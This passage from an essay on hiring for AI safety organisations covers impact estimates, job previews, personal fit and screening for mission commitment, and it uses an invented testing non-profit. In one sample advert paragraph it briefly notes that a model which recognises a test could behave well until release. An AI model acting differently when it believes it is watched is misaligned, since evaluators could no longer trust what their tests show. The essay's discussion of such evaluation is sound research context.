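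0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0003, or 0.03%

If the catastrophe would have killed all 8 billion people, a 0.03% chance of preventing it saves 2.4 million lives on average. That estimate changes a lot when any one of the guesses behind it changes, so the reason to accept the job may not be as overwhelming as it looks.

| Guess | Lower value | Answer | Higher value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
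| Catastrophe (10%) | 1% | 0.003% | 50% | 0.15% |
| Project bears on the cause (20%) | 5% | 0.0075% | 50% | 0.075% |
| Project succeeds (5%) | 1% | 0.006% | 20% | 0.12% |
| Nobody else would do it (30%) | 3% | 0.003% | 90% | 0.09% |

None of these alternatives is absurd. Choosing all the lower values gives 0.000015%, and choosing all the higher ones gives 4.5%, which is 300,000 times as much. So people who already want the job can reach an impressive number without making any guess that looks dishonest.

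An estimate of one person's effect on the risk can easily be too high. If 2,000 people in a field each claimed to reduce a 10% risk by 0.03 percentage points, their claims would add up to 60 percentage points. Some of these claims may overlap, because several projects may all have been needed to prevent the same catastrophe. If they don't overlap, the average person can't reduce the risk by more than 0.005 percentage points, even if the field removes it entirely, so a recruit who claims 0.03 is assuming an effect at least six times the average.

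The sum also leaves out harm. Suppose the project has a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps because it helps a company build powerful models sooner. The recruit would then, on net, raise the risk by 0.02 percentage points. Of an employer's four doubts, the easiest to forget when doing a sum like this is whether the employer does more good than harm.

But the sum can also be too low, because it counts only one way of helping. A project that fails may still train a researcher who succeeds at the next one, or produce evidence that persuades a government to act. The recruit may also free another good candidate for other useful work.

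The guesses also depend on one another. Anthropic expects safety research to have the most effect in its intermediate scenario, where the problem is hard but solvable. Suppose the recruit concludes that safety is close to impossible and raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 50%. The recruit should then also lower the chance that the project succeeds, say from 5% to 0.5%. The answer becomes 0.015%, half of what it was, although the estimated risk is five times as high. A higher estimate of the risk is therefore not always a stronger reason to take a particular job.

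*The Economics of p(doom)* treats a similar calculation more cautiously. It breaks the probability of catastrophe into four parts and finds values that match various experts' published guesses, but it describes these values as rough and does not use them to make a prediction. An employer should be equally careful and leave the final percentage out of its advert. It can instead give facts it knows better than the candidate does, such as whether the project would go ahead without that person and whether another group is already doing the same work.

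### A paragraph for Larkfield

Larkfield, the invented non-profit that tests whether AI models pursue goals of their own, has already told applicants why it exists. It now has to tell them what it doubts. Its founders might be tempted to write this:

> We approach our work with humility, in a field where much remains uncertain.

The sentence sounds modest, but no reader could use it to decide anything. A better paragraph deals with the four doubts in turn:

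> In October 2026 each of our 20 staff estimated the chance of an AI takeover by 2050. The answers ran from 2% to 70%, and half were between 8% and 30%. We don't know whether our tests make a takeover less likely. A model that recognises a test could behave well until its release. Last year we reported nine problems to developers, and we know of only three that they fixed. We could also do harm, because a developer might use a clean result from us to justify releasing a dangerous model. We publish the limits of every test to make that harder, but two of us think we should stop testing for developers. If you turn this job down, we will probably hire someone else within six months and postpone one of our four planned tests until then.

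The range describes what the staff believe and does not measure the danger itself. The three fixes out of nine give applicants a record they can ask about. The last sentence is less flattering than a promise of impact, but it lets candidates replace the hardest guess in their estimate with something close to a fact. If they joined, one test would happen up to six months sooner, and someone might run it better.

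Larkfield should put the paragraph after the description of the work, when readers already know what the tests are. It should repeat the staff poll every year. The two people who disagree should check that the paragraph states their view fairly, and candidates who reach the final interview should be able to talk to one of them without a founder in the room.

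## How to describe the job and judge personal fit

Larkfield can tell candidates what would happen if nobody took the job. How much a candidate would add depends on how well they would do it, which neither side knows at the start. An accurate description of the daily work helps both sides estimate this better. It should also cover the job's personal downsides, because a recruit who believes in the mission may put up with a great deal before complaining.

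### Personal fit

Personal fit is how well a particular person is likely to do in a role, compared with others who might fill it. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, an older article, defines it as a ratio: the person's long-term productivity in the job, divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. Someone with a fit of 2 would get twice as much done as the average holder of the job. The article then uses fit as a multiplier:

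total impact = average impact of the job × personal fit

The multiplier can be large. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, the current version of the advice, cites a study of leaders in many fields in which the top 10% produced about half of all contributions and the bottom 50% about 15%. On those figures, the average member of the top tenth produced about 17 times as much as the average member of the bottom half. Some of that difference is luck, and nobody can reliably predict who will end up where.

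Someone can be committed to a mission and still be a poor fit for a particular job. Suppose a former hospital administrator thinks about AI takeover constantly and wants to do research on it, but would be a weak researcher and an excellent head of operations.

| | Research post | Operations post |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output of an average person | 10 | 6 |
| Her personal fit | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Her yearly output | 4 | 10.8 |
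| Change compared with hiring an average person | −6 | +4.8 |

If dedication led her to work 25% longer hours, her research output would rise from 4 to 5, which is still half of what an average researcher would produce. She would do harm by taking the research post, unless the person she displaced found equally useful work. If the operations post would otherwise stay empty, as many such posts in the field do, she would add the full 10.8 by taking it.

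The formula can mislead people who are able to coordinate. EA Forum's *Personal fit* points out that they may produce more in total if someone takes a job with a lower personal fit. Suppose two founders, Ruth and Tom, must divide a research post worth 10 and an operations post worth 6, with each value multiplied by the holder's fit. Ruth has a fit of 1.5 in both, while Tom has 1.2 in research and 0.5 in operations. If Ruth does the research, they produce 15 + 3 = 18. If she runs operations, they produce 9 + 12 = 21, although her own output is lower.

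### Fit with the job and fit with the organisation

Organisational psychologists distinguish fit with the job from fit with the organisation, though people often confuse the two. A person fits a job if their abilities match its demands or if it meets their needs. Fit with the organisation usually means sharing its values or goals, so agreeing with its mission is this kind of fit. *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) combined 172 studies of these and other kinds of fit. The table gives the main correlations (1 or −1 would be a perfect relationship).

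| | Fit with the job | Fit with the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Intention to quit | −0.46 | −0.35 |
| Overall performance | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Actually leaving | −0.08 | −0.14 |

One very large study weakens the correlations for organisational fit. Without it, they are 0.50 with satisfaction and −0.47 with intention to quit, so both kinds of fit are linked to staff contentment to a similar degree.

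Job fit and organisational fit differ more in how they relate to performance. Job fit has a correlation of 0.20 with performance, which means that about 56% of people with above-average job fit perform better than average, if both measures follow a bell curve. For organisational fit the share is 52%, barely better than chance. People who fit the organisation did do more outside their formal duties, such as helping colleagues (a correlation of 0.27). An employer that hires for agreement with its mission can expect loyal and helpful staff, but it learns almost nothing from that agreement about how well they will do the work.

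Even the figure for job fit is modest, and the results varied so much between studies that in some settings the relationship may not exist. The match between a person's abilities and the job's demands predicted performance less well (0.12) than the match between the job and the person's needs (0.20), presumably because employers had already turned away most people who plainly lacked the abilities. Kristof-Brown and her co-authors had expected the match with abilities to be the best predictor.

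People are also poor at telling the two kinds of fit apart. When employees rated their own fit, their ratings for the job and the organisation correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.24 in four small studies that measured fit objectively. Someone who loves an organisation's purpose may therefore assume they would suit its work, as the hospital administrator did.

### How realistic job previews work

A realistic job preview is an account of a job, given before hiring, that includes its drawbacks. It might be a conversation, a video or a page of text, and might cover duties, pay, supervision, colleagues and emotional demands. *Too Legit to Quit?* (Solove, 2015), a doctoral dissertation, lists four ways the psychologist John Wanous thought previews might reduce resignations. Some unsuitable people withdraw. Those who join have lower expectations, so the job disappoints them less. They have time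 to think about how to cope with the hard parts. They also trust an employer that volunteered bad news.

Realistic job previews have a small effect on resignations. *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes* (Phillips, 1998) combined 40 studies, and Earnest, Allen and Landis published another meta-analysis in 2011. According to Solove, the average correlation between previews and all departures was −0.05 in the first and −0.04 in the second. For voluntary departures alone, the correlations were −0.06 and −0.07.

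If about a fifth of new staff resign in their first year, a correlation of −0.07 means that roughly 23% leave without a preview and 17% with one. The preview prevents one resignation in every 18 hires, so an organisation that hires four people a year would keep one extra person every four or five years. That is too few for it to notice, but a page of honest text takes little effort to write.

Results from individual experiments vary around that average. In a hospital experiment in *An Exploratory Investigation into Theoretical Mechanisms Underlying Realistic Job Previews*, 8.5% of nurses who received a preview quit, compared with 17.8% of those who didn't, though the difference could be due to chance. Solove found no significant effect from a preview for call-centre staff. Earnest and colleagues found larger effects for managers and people with a college education, which is mildly encouraging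 for safety organisations.

Researchers used to think that previews worked by lowering candidates' expectations. QIC-WD's *Realistic Job Previews*, a summary by an American workforce research centre, says the 2011 analysis instead suggests that candidates who hear about the drawbacks conclude that the employer is honest, and take this as a sign that it will look after them. An earlier meta-analysis had found that previews made employers seem less honest, but that result rested on only four studies. If previews work mainly by making the employer seem honest, a preview that lists three trivial drawbacks and hides the serious one could backfire once the recruit finds out.

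Candour may put applicants off. QIC-WD warns that job previews make an employer less attractive and advises caution where applicants are scarce. But Phillips found that people who saw a preview were less likely to drop out of recruitment. Losing applicants would matter more for operations posts than for oversubscribed fellowships.

Employers can avoid the loss by giving the preview just after hiring, when Earnest and colleagues found it slightly more effective. This may suit a manager who only wants fewer resignations, but it doesn't help a recruit who has already left another job and moved to a new city. Solove cites Buckley and colleagues, who argue that employers have an ethical duty to give realistic information however weak its measured effects are, and this duty is hard to meet after the recruit has signed the contract.

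### What to disclose about this work

**The odds of getting in** affect far more people than any other drawback, because most applicants never become staff. In 2026 one safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects job. At another, a hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who immediately looked qualified. If both figures held for the same job, a random applicant would have a 1 in 670 chance and a clearly qualified one about 1 in 20. Fellowships such as MATS are not much easier to get into.

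Interviews that year with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field show how those odds affect applicants. They had about 15 years of experience on average, in technology, law, government, health care and other fields. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in all. Another finished weeks of tests, then met a final interviewer who was not familiar with that work. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to try, and seven at some point felt they could not keep going.

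Most of the 18 came forward after an article about the field's hiring problems, so the group probably leaves out people who moved easily. Some of the 18 may also have been unsuitable. One employer found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

But other employers seem to have tested the wrong thing. Five people involved in hiring described values questions, such as which events a candidate had attended, that mostly revealed how well the candidate knew the community. Someone who had worked in public health for more than 20 years kept hearing that government employees are too rigid for AI safety, although that person's job had largely been to make decisions with too little information. An employer that in practice hires only former fellows should say so in the advert. If 500 people each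 spend four hours applying for one post, the 499 who fail spend nearly 2,000 hours between them.

**Short-term funding.** A non-profit that depends on grants should tell candidates how many months of funding it has and what happens to the job when the money runs out. Newcomers often have even less security than its permanent staff, because they start on a fellowship of a few months or a grant to cover a career change. Three of the 18 professionals had obtained such a fellowship or grant. Three said they could afford to change careers but knew people who could not.

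Someone who tests models for signs of takeover gets less feedback than a web developer, who finds out within a day whether a page loads. The tester may never learn whether a test mattered, because success means that a takeover did not happen. The employer can at least say how often AI developers acted on its reports, as Larkfield does.

Managers may also give little feedback. A resident at Constellation, the shared office for safety organisations, wrote in 2026 that poor communication and unclear expectations from senior people had surprised several residents. The resident described some of those people as excellent in an emergency but otherwise unreliable. Candidates can ask who would manage them and how often they would meet.

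**Plans that change.** Even Google DeepMind's safety team expected to miss one or two of its goals for 2025. A smaller group with less money should expect to miss more. New models can also make a test pointless before it is finished. A recruit who wants to spend five years on one question should know how many of last year's projects the employer abandoned.

**Strain.** In a 2026 survey of about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, 68% reported difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Respondents chose to take part and many did not work on AI, so these percentages may be too high or too low for those who do. The survey also did not compare these jobs with other demanding ones.

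The Constellation resident said the strain builds up partly because people in the Bay Area who live and socialise with others in the field seldom get away from the subject. A fellow resident had arrived well connected and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field, then burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. Workload alone did not seem to explain the burnout. A senior programme manager suggested that high stakes make it harder to justify stopping, even for people who work ordinary hours.

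An employer can tell recruits how many hours people work, whether they answer messages at weekends, and whether they can live outside the Bay Area. These details matter most to mid-career applicants, who may have a partner, children or a city they don't want to leave.

The description should also use a job title that outsiders recognise. Five of the professionals had seen posts that combined several unrelated functions, apparently because the organisation had put all its unmet needs into one advert. Four complained of terms with no equivalent in their industries. An experienced product manager or accountant searching under the usual job title would not find such a post.

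### Callings and what employers may ask

Some people experience their work as a calling, something they feel they were meant to do and would be wrong to abandon. For *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers, then surveyed zookeepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Those with a sense of calling identified strongly with their work and found wider meaning in it. A BYU News article, *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, adds that they were more satisfied with it. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty and to give up pay, personal time and comfort for it.

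A researcher who believes their work might help prevent an AI takeover has at least as strong a reason as the zookeepers to feel such a duty. Nobody needs to pressure them into working on Sunday. But the zookeepers with a calling also held their zoos to a higher standard, so an employer that takes advantage of dedicated staff may find that they become its harshest critics.

Other people are no more likely than the worker to object to an unfair sacrifice. In *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation*, a set of seven studies and a meta-analysis, Kim, Campbell and colleagues (2020) found that people consider poor treatment more acceptable when the worker is passionate about the job. The treatment included unpaid work, giving up a weekend with family, and demeaning tasks unrelated to the job. A manager, a funder or a sympathetic friend might see an exhausted researcher and think that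 at least the researcher loves the work.

Not every sacrifice is exploitative. A non-profit that advertises $150,000 for work that would pay $400,000 at an AI company is offering a trade that candidates can refuse. It is different if the same non-profit hires someone for a 40-hour week and later tells them that the stakes for humanity are too high for them to go home on time. By then the recruit has given up other offers, and the moral pressure makes the new demand hard to refuse.

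A manager can check a request by considering whether they would ask the same of a competent colleague who took the job for the salary. Few would ask that colleague to do an unpaid trial, cover a vacant post for six months without extra pay, or keep quiet about a bad supervisor for the good of the cause. Employers aren't entitled to these things from people who believe in the mission. They also should not use the mission to make someone feel guilty for leaving, especially when that person might do more for it in a job that suits them better.

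Real emergencies happen, such as when a developer hands over a model three days before release. An employer can describe them in advance, pay for the extra hours or give time off in return, and let people with other obligations say no.

### Cheap tests of fit

Candidates can learn a good deal about their fit before giving anything up. 80,000 Hours suggests a ladder of tests, starting with the cheapest:

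| Test | Time |
|---|---|
| Read about the work | 2–5 hours |
| Talk to one person who does it | 2 hours |
| Ask a friend for an outside view | 2 hours |
| Talk to three more people and read a book or two | 20 hours |
| Do a short project or related volunteering | 1–4 weeks |
| Take an internship, trial post or course of study | 2–24 months |

The first four steps take less than a working week. Candidates who discover during them that they hate reading model transcripts can avoid taking a job they would later quit. The friend should be from outside the field and have known the candidate before they became interested in AI, since such a person may notice changes that colleagues would miss.

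Candidates should talk to at least one person who has left the employer, because current staff may be loyal or careful about what they say. Candidates can ask what an ordinary week was like, which expectation turned out to be wrong, and what would have made the person stay. Former staff can be bitter, so asking two is better. They can also be cautious, because in a small field they may need a reference. One candidate admitted holding back criticism of an organisation's hiring for that reason.

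A short project should include the dull part of the job as well as the interesting part. Someone considering a job testing AI models could spend a weekend running a published test on a freely available model, then write two pages on why the results might be wrong. If they enjoy running the test but never finish the two pages, the job may not suit them.

Employers can use a paid trial for the same purpose. The 80,000 Hours guide reports that scores on work samples correlate at 0.33 with later job performance, while years of relevant experience correlate at only 0.07, so a long CV is weak evidence that someone will do the job well. A correlation of 0.33 is not high either, since it means that about 61% of those who score above average become above-average performers, as do 39% of those who score below. An employer should pay for any trial longer than a couple of hours and let people do it remotely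 where possible, since a candidate with a job, children or visa problems may be unable to spend three days in another country.

80,000 Hours also advises people to apply for many jobs and see which they are offered, because employers are good judges of who will perform well. This advice is less useful here than in most fields. When 20 qualified people compete for one post, 19 are rejected and few learn why, so a rejection is very weak evidence of poor fit. A candidate learns more from one trial that ends with feedback than from ten unexplained rejections.

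### Larkfield describes the job

Larkfield is hiring a tester. Its founders put this paragraph after the opening sentence about their purpose and before the one about their doubts:

> You would spend about half of each week building tests and reading what AI models did in them, a quarter checking colleagues' results, and the rest writing reports. Most tests find nothing. Last year we abandoned two of our six tests halfway through because new models had made them useless. People do well here if they write clear code and like finding their own mistakes. You don't need a doctorate or a previous job in AI safety. We pay $160,000 for a 40-hour week. Twice last year a developer sent us a model just before its release, and some testers worked the weekend and took the days off later. We have money for 14 months, and the job will end if we can't raise more. Some of us find the subject hard to stop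 thinking about in the evening, and one of the four people who have left gave that as a reason for leaving. We expect about 400 applications. We will give 30 people a two-hour exercise, invite four to a two-day trial at $600 a day, and decide within eight weeks. Those four can talk to a former tester without us there.

A parent can tell from this whether the weekends would be a problem, and someone with a mortgage can weigh the 14 months. An applicant from a bank's software team who might have doubted they were eligible learns that they are. The trial would cost Larkfield $4,800, about a week and a half of the tester's salary.

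Larkfield has only four former employees, so colleagues could easily guess who left because of the strain. The founders should ask that person's permission before printing the sentence. They should also write a separate paragraph for each kind of job, because an accountant at Larkfield would never read a model's output and would want to know about the audit instead. Six months after the new tester starts, the founders should ask which sentence turned out to be wrong and correct it before they advertise again.

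## How to select for commitment to the mission

Larkfield's exercise and trial will show which of its 400 applicants write clear code, but not who would insist on publishing an unwelcome result when a developer threatens to stop sending models. For that, employers look for mission alignment, which means that a recruit agrees with the mission and is willing to act on it when that requires sacrifice. Anyone can claim to agree, and it is hard to tell whether people will make a sacrifice before they have to.

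### Why employers want it

Safety work is often hard to supervise. A tester who sees an odd result can spend another week on it or dismiss it as noise, and the manager may never learn whether that was the right choice. Besley and Ghatak's model shows why such an employer would want someone who cares about the outcome.

Staff also have to make decisions that their instructions don't cover. Farquhar and Shah look for self-starters because their team at Google DeepMind works with "deep uncertainty and difficult trade-offs". Anthropic says in its values statement, which Fore quotes, that a shared purpose lets staff act quickly together.

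Some of those decisions could cost the employer a lot of money. According to Fore, Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop building AI if it concluded that nobody could build it safely. Stopping would destroy much of the staff's wealth, and people who had joined for the shares might fight the decision.

Small non-profits also want people with motives besides pay because they can't match technology companies' salaries, according to BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. BlueDot, a training organisation, spoke to hiring managers in research, policy and communications, who struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. Few candidates have five years' experience in the field, so these employers accept a strong record elsewhere if the person can explain why the work matters to them and, ideally,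 has made career choices that reflect it. BlueDot does not say how many managers gave each answer. It also says that employers regard its own free 30-hour course as a strong sign of motivation, but it has an interest in reporting this.

Shared values may help employers keep staff. *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006) found a correlation of 0.24 between fit with the organisation and staying in the job. The correlation was 0.38 when fit meant shared values, though few studies had measured this. Fit's correlation with job performance was only 0.15. Kristof-Brown and colleagues had found weaker links between fit and both staying and performance. All the performance studies measured existing employees, so they can't show how well fit works for choosing among applicants. Arthur and colleagues advise employers to check that fit predicts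 something useful in their own organisation before using it to hire.

### What employers ask candidates

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee whom colleagues have nominated for the task. Axios reported in August 2026 that one interviewer asked an applicant how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that Anthropic suggests questions to interviewers but doesn't fully script the interviews. Interviewers also ask about a moral dilemma the candidate has faced and how they handled it.

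A candidate who fails Anthropic's interview has almost no chance of a job, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg Businessweek. Anthropic also expects candidates to think critically about the company. Some candidates told Bloomberg that the experience was more like therapy than an interview.

One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had answered the stock question honestly. They said they would not be happy and wanted to do good while building a business that could last. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," the candidate added. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the interviewer scored the answer, but later applicants can read the post, and many will conclude they should sound relaxed about losing money.

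Another problem is that the question concerns feelings, while the company needs to predict actions. A parent with a mortgage might be miserable at the loss and still support the decision, while someone without such worries might accept the loss cheerfully but never dare to propose stopping.

In the written note that starts an application to Google DeepMind's safety team, Farquhar and Shah encourage applicants to write one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and one on why they want the job, in "simple blunt language". They warn that a real person will read the note and will dislike jargon and empty phrases. They find mission alignment especially hard to judge from a CV, so they tell people without relevant experience to explain why they want to change direction. A short screening interview follows, which they designed not to reward a lot of practice.

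The note gives outsiders a chance to explain themselves and spares the reader pages of corporate prose. But applicants can make up a blunt paragraph as easily as a flowery one, or have an AI model write it in either style.

The Decoder reports that candidates who buy private coaching pay an average of $4,600, and that the coaches include current OpenAI and Anthropic employees who work anonymously. Aline Lerner, who founded an interview preparation company, told Bloomberg that a few thousand dollars is worth paying if a salary then rises by $200,000. On those figures, the coaching pays for itself within a year if it raises the chance of getting the job by 2.3 percentage points. Some of the coaching is presumably for technical interviews, but a coach who knows the culture interview can teach candidates what to say in it.

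### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want the same thing. For example, an applicant who hates reading model transcripts has good reason to say so to an employer whose staff spend nearly all their time reading them. Cheap talk is much less informative about commitment, because everyone who wants the job has the same reason to claim to be committed.

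A costly signal is an action that is worthwhile for people who have a certain quality and too expensive for people who don't. Suppose applicants can spend a year at a small safety project that pays $60,000 less than their current job. A committed applicant values the work at $50,000, so the year costs them a net $10,000. An uncommitted applicant bears the full $60,000. Both need the year to qualify for a better job later.

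| | Committed applicant | Uncommitted applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Real cost of the year | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Net gain if the later job is worth an extra $40,000 | $30,000 | −$20,000 |
| Net gain if the later job is worth an extra $1 million | $990,000 | $940,000 |

If the later job is worth an extra $40,000, only the committed applicant will spend the year at the project, so an employer can treat that year on a CV as some evidence of commitment. If the job comes with $1 million in shares, an uncommitted applicant will do it too. The more an employer pays, the larger the sacrifice it must look for. A non-profit with modest salaries can therefore learn more from the same year than a rich AI company can. A free 30-hour course is weak evidence for either employer, since 30 hours is little to give up for a chance at a well-paid job.

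Another flaw of costly signals is that some people can send them more easily than others. In *Organizations prioritising neat signals of EA alignment might systematically miss good candidates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a structural engineer with 18 years' experience described applying for six junior operations jobs at effective altruist organisations. Five did not reply and the sixth rejected the engineer without an interview. The engineer had followed the movement for four years, given money and changed career because of it, but had written no forum posts and was unknown in its networks. Applications went much better once the engineer had more of the usual signals.

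Six applications are weak evidence, and other candidates may have been stronger. But the engineer pointed out that people with savings find it easier to volunteer, take unpaid internships and spend evenings on a forum. An employer that counts these activities as commitment may be measuring spare time and money. One employer replied that even very involved people often have nothing on their CVs to show it, and recommended asking applicants directly. It also said that some of its jobs did not require any agreement with the movement.

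### What a good answer is worth

Asking directly brings back the problem of cheap talk, and some invented numbers show how serious it is. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for jobs at an AI company and 300 of them are committed to its mission. In the interview, 90% of the committed applicants answer the question about the mission well, and so do 20% of the others. The company hears 270 good answers from committed people and 140 from the rest. The chance that a good answer comes from a committed person is

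0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66, or 66%

Suppose coaching raises the share of uncommitted people who give good answers from 20% to 60%. Their good answers increase from 140 to 420, and the chance that someone who gives a good answer is committed falls to 39%, compared with the 30% the company could have assumed without interviewing anyone.

| Committed share of applicants | Committed people who answer well | Others who answer well | Chance that a good answer comes from a committed person |
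|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| 30% | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| 30% | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 10% | 90% | 60% | 14% |

In the third row, some committed people lose marks for admitting that money matters to them, as the candidate on Blind may have done, so the company learns nothing from the interview. In the last row, high pay has attracted so many uncommitted applicants that they give most of the good answers.

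A bad answer is more informative, because only 30 of the 310 people in the second row, who answer badly, are committed. The company can use the interview to turn people down with some confidence, but it shouldn't treat a good answer as proof of commitment.

A company can improve the odds by adding evidence that is harder to produce. Suppose that half of the committed applicants, and a tenth of the others, have made a sacrifice that a referee can confirm. If these shares are the same among people who answered well, 135 committed people and 42 others have both a good answer and a confirmed sacrifice. The chance that an applicant with both is committed is 76%, compared with 39% for a good answer alone. But a company that insisted on both would turn away 165 of its 300 committed applicants, including people like the engineer who had shown their commitment in ways that employers didn't recognise.

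### Better evidence

Interviewers tend to trust their impressions of people's values, and employers act on those impressions. In *Interviewers' Perceptions of Person-Organization Fit and Organizational Selection Decisions* (Cable and Judge, 1997), 38 recruiters at an American university described their organisations' values and those they saw in 93 applicants. The applicants separately described their own values. The match recruiters perceived was only weakly related to the actual match (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 would be perfect). Recruiters also saw a better fit in applicants they liked or found attractive. Of the applicants they thought fitted "to a large degree", 48% received job offers, compared with 12% of those rated as fitting "to some degree" and none of the 28 rated lower.

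Employers can do better by standardising the interview. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers against criteria set in advance. The table gives correlations between scores on several hiring methods and later job performance, taken from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In about nine workplaces in ten, the correlation should be higher than the figure in the last column.

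| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Questionnaire about past experience, scored by what has predicted success | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Most of the estimates fell because earlier researchers had overcorrected for the fact that employers see only how the people they hire perform. Those people usually vary less than the whole pool of applicants, which makes a hiring method look worse than it is, but researchers had applied large corrections even to studies that needed little or none.

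The structured interview now ranks first, with a correlation more than twice that of the unstructured interview. Anthropic's culture interview, as the former employee described it, is between structured and unstructured. If one candidate has to imagine that the company's stock is worth nothing and another discusses safety trade-offs in general, the company can't easily compare their answers.

All these figures are for predicting job performance, and nobody appears to have published a comparable table for commitment. The methods at the top all sample behaviour close to the job, and an employer can do the same when assessing commitment. An interviewer could ask every candidate to describe a time when they told an employer something it did not want to hear. The score would depend on what the candidate did and what they lost by doing it, and a referee could confirm the story. Anthropic's question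 about a moral quandary would work in the same way if someone checked the answers. Candidates could still be coached to tell a true story better, but inventing one is risky in a field where many people know one another.

A paid work trial can show how candidates handle a tempting result. Larkfield might give its four finalists a test with a hidden bug that makes an ordinary model appear to be scheming. Some candidates will write up the alarming result without looking for a bug. Someone who wants the job for the salary might find it, while someone eager to expose a dangerous AI might not. Larkfield should hire the person who finds the bug. It needs to know about candidates' motives mainly for situations that it can't observe or simulate. A trial can't reproduce, for example, the pressure of a decision that would cost someone millions of dollars.

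### How organisations grow alike

Employers that select for commitment may end up selecting for agreement on everything else. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described how this happens without anyone planning it. People apply to organisations that seem to share their values, the organisations choose the applicants most like themselves, and recruits who turn out not to fit in leave. Arthur and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a closer fit is always better, partly because of the risk of groupthink.

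Even if the effect of each step is mild, the combined effect can be large. Suppose that half of the people qualified to work at a non-profit expect an AI takeover and half doubt it. Those who expect one are twice as likely to apply, to get the job if they apply, and to stay if they get it. They make up 67% of applicants, 80% of recruits and 89% of those who remain, who then write the next advert and conduct the next interviews.

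Knowing the community's vocabulary doesn't show that an applicant is committed to the mission. One fieldbuilder's advice to experienced professionals who kept getting rejected listed nine books to read, ten thinkers to know about and a set of technical concepts. An applicant who knows all this has spent time around the community, but may not care about takeover. Someone pretending to care could learn most of it in a few weeks, and a committed security engineer from a bank might be rejected for not recognising a phrase.

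The fieldbuilder also expected hiring managers to prefer a less experienced person who shared their outlook to an experienced one who might argue about which AI risks matter most. That would be a mistake for an organisation that tests AI models, especially in a field that already has a reputation for insularity. Someone who has spent 20 years testing aircraft software may know several ways a dangerous system can pass a test, and may be the only person willing to say that a colleague's favourite method has the same flaw.

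A hiring manager at a small AI governance group said that applicants must take AI takeover risk seriously and have thought about it, but needn't know terms such as "takeoff speed" (how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it). The manager had tried to recruit beyond the usual circles while keeping the same focus on the mission.

### Agreeing on the goal and disputing the plan

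Employers can reply that people who share a goal are free to argue about how to reach it. Farquhar and Shah say that any member of their team can raise an objection and be heard. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic tells staff to put the mission first and to assume good intentions "even in disagreement". A shared goal can make disputes easier to settle, because both sides judge a plan by the same result.

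The reply fails if an employer treats its own plan as part of the goal. A researcher who thinks Anthropic's models make a takeover more likely may be as committed to preventing one as anyone there, yet an interviewer could mistake the criticism for a lack of commitment. Google DeepMind's team wants people who accept that AGI might come soon, but that is a forecast, and someone who expects AGI in 2050 could want the same outcome.

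Larkfield can test candidates' commitment to the goal and to the plan with a different interviewer and a separate score for each. The first interviewer would ask why anyone should check whether AI models pursue goals of their own, and what the candidate has done that shows they care about the answer. A candidate who puts the chance of a takeover at 2% could score full marks. The interviewer would also ask what the candidate would do if a developer threatened to stop sending models unless Larkfield softened a report. Larkfield should tell candidates beforehand that they can admit to needing the salary.

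The second interviewer would send candidates Larkfield's plan a day early and ask for the best case against it. Candidates who agreed with everything would score low. One of the two staff who want to stop testing for developers could conduct this interview, since they are unlikely to reward loyalty to the plan. Candidates can rehearse criticism too, so the interviewer should introduce a new fact halfway through. For example, if a candidate objects that developers ignore Larkfield's reports, the interviewer could ask what would change if developers had fixed all nine of last year's problems instead of three.

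Larkfield can use its yearly staff poll to check its hiring process. If the range of takeover estimates narrows after several rounds of hiring, and no new evidence explains the change, the interviewers have probably been choosing people for their opinions.

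## When conduct departs from the stated mission

An employer that selects people for commitment to its mission will have staff who notice when it departs from that mission. Some will feel that the employer has broken a promise, even an unwritten one.

Organisational psychologists study such promises as part of the psychological contract, which is what an employee believes the employer has promised, whether or not it is written down. Denise Rousseau gave the idea its modern form in 1989. The belief can come from an advert, an interviewer's remark or something a founder said on a podcast, and the employer may not know about it. People who assumed that Epoch AI existed to reduce existential risk felt let down, even though Epoch had never said that it did.

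Jeffery Thompson and Stuart Bunderson argued in *Violations of Principle* (2003) that an employer's commitment to a cause can be part of what employees receive for their work, along with money and sometimes support and belonging. If the employer abandons the cause, employees who care about it can feel cheated even when their salary arrives on time and their manager is kind.

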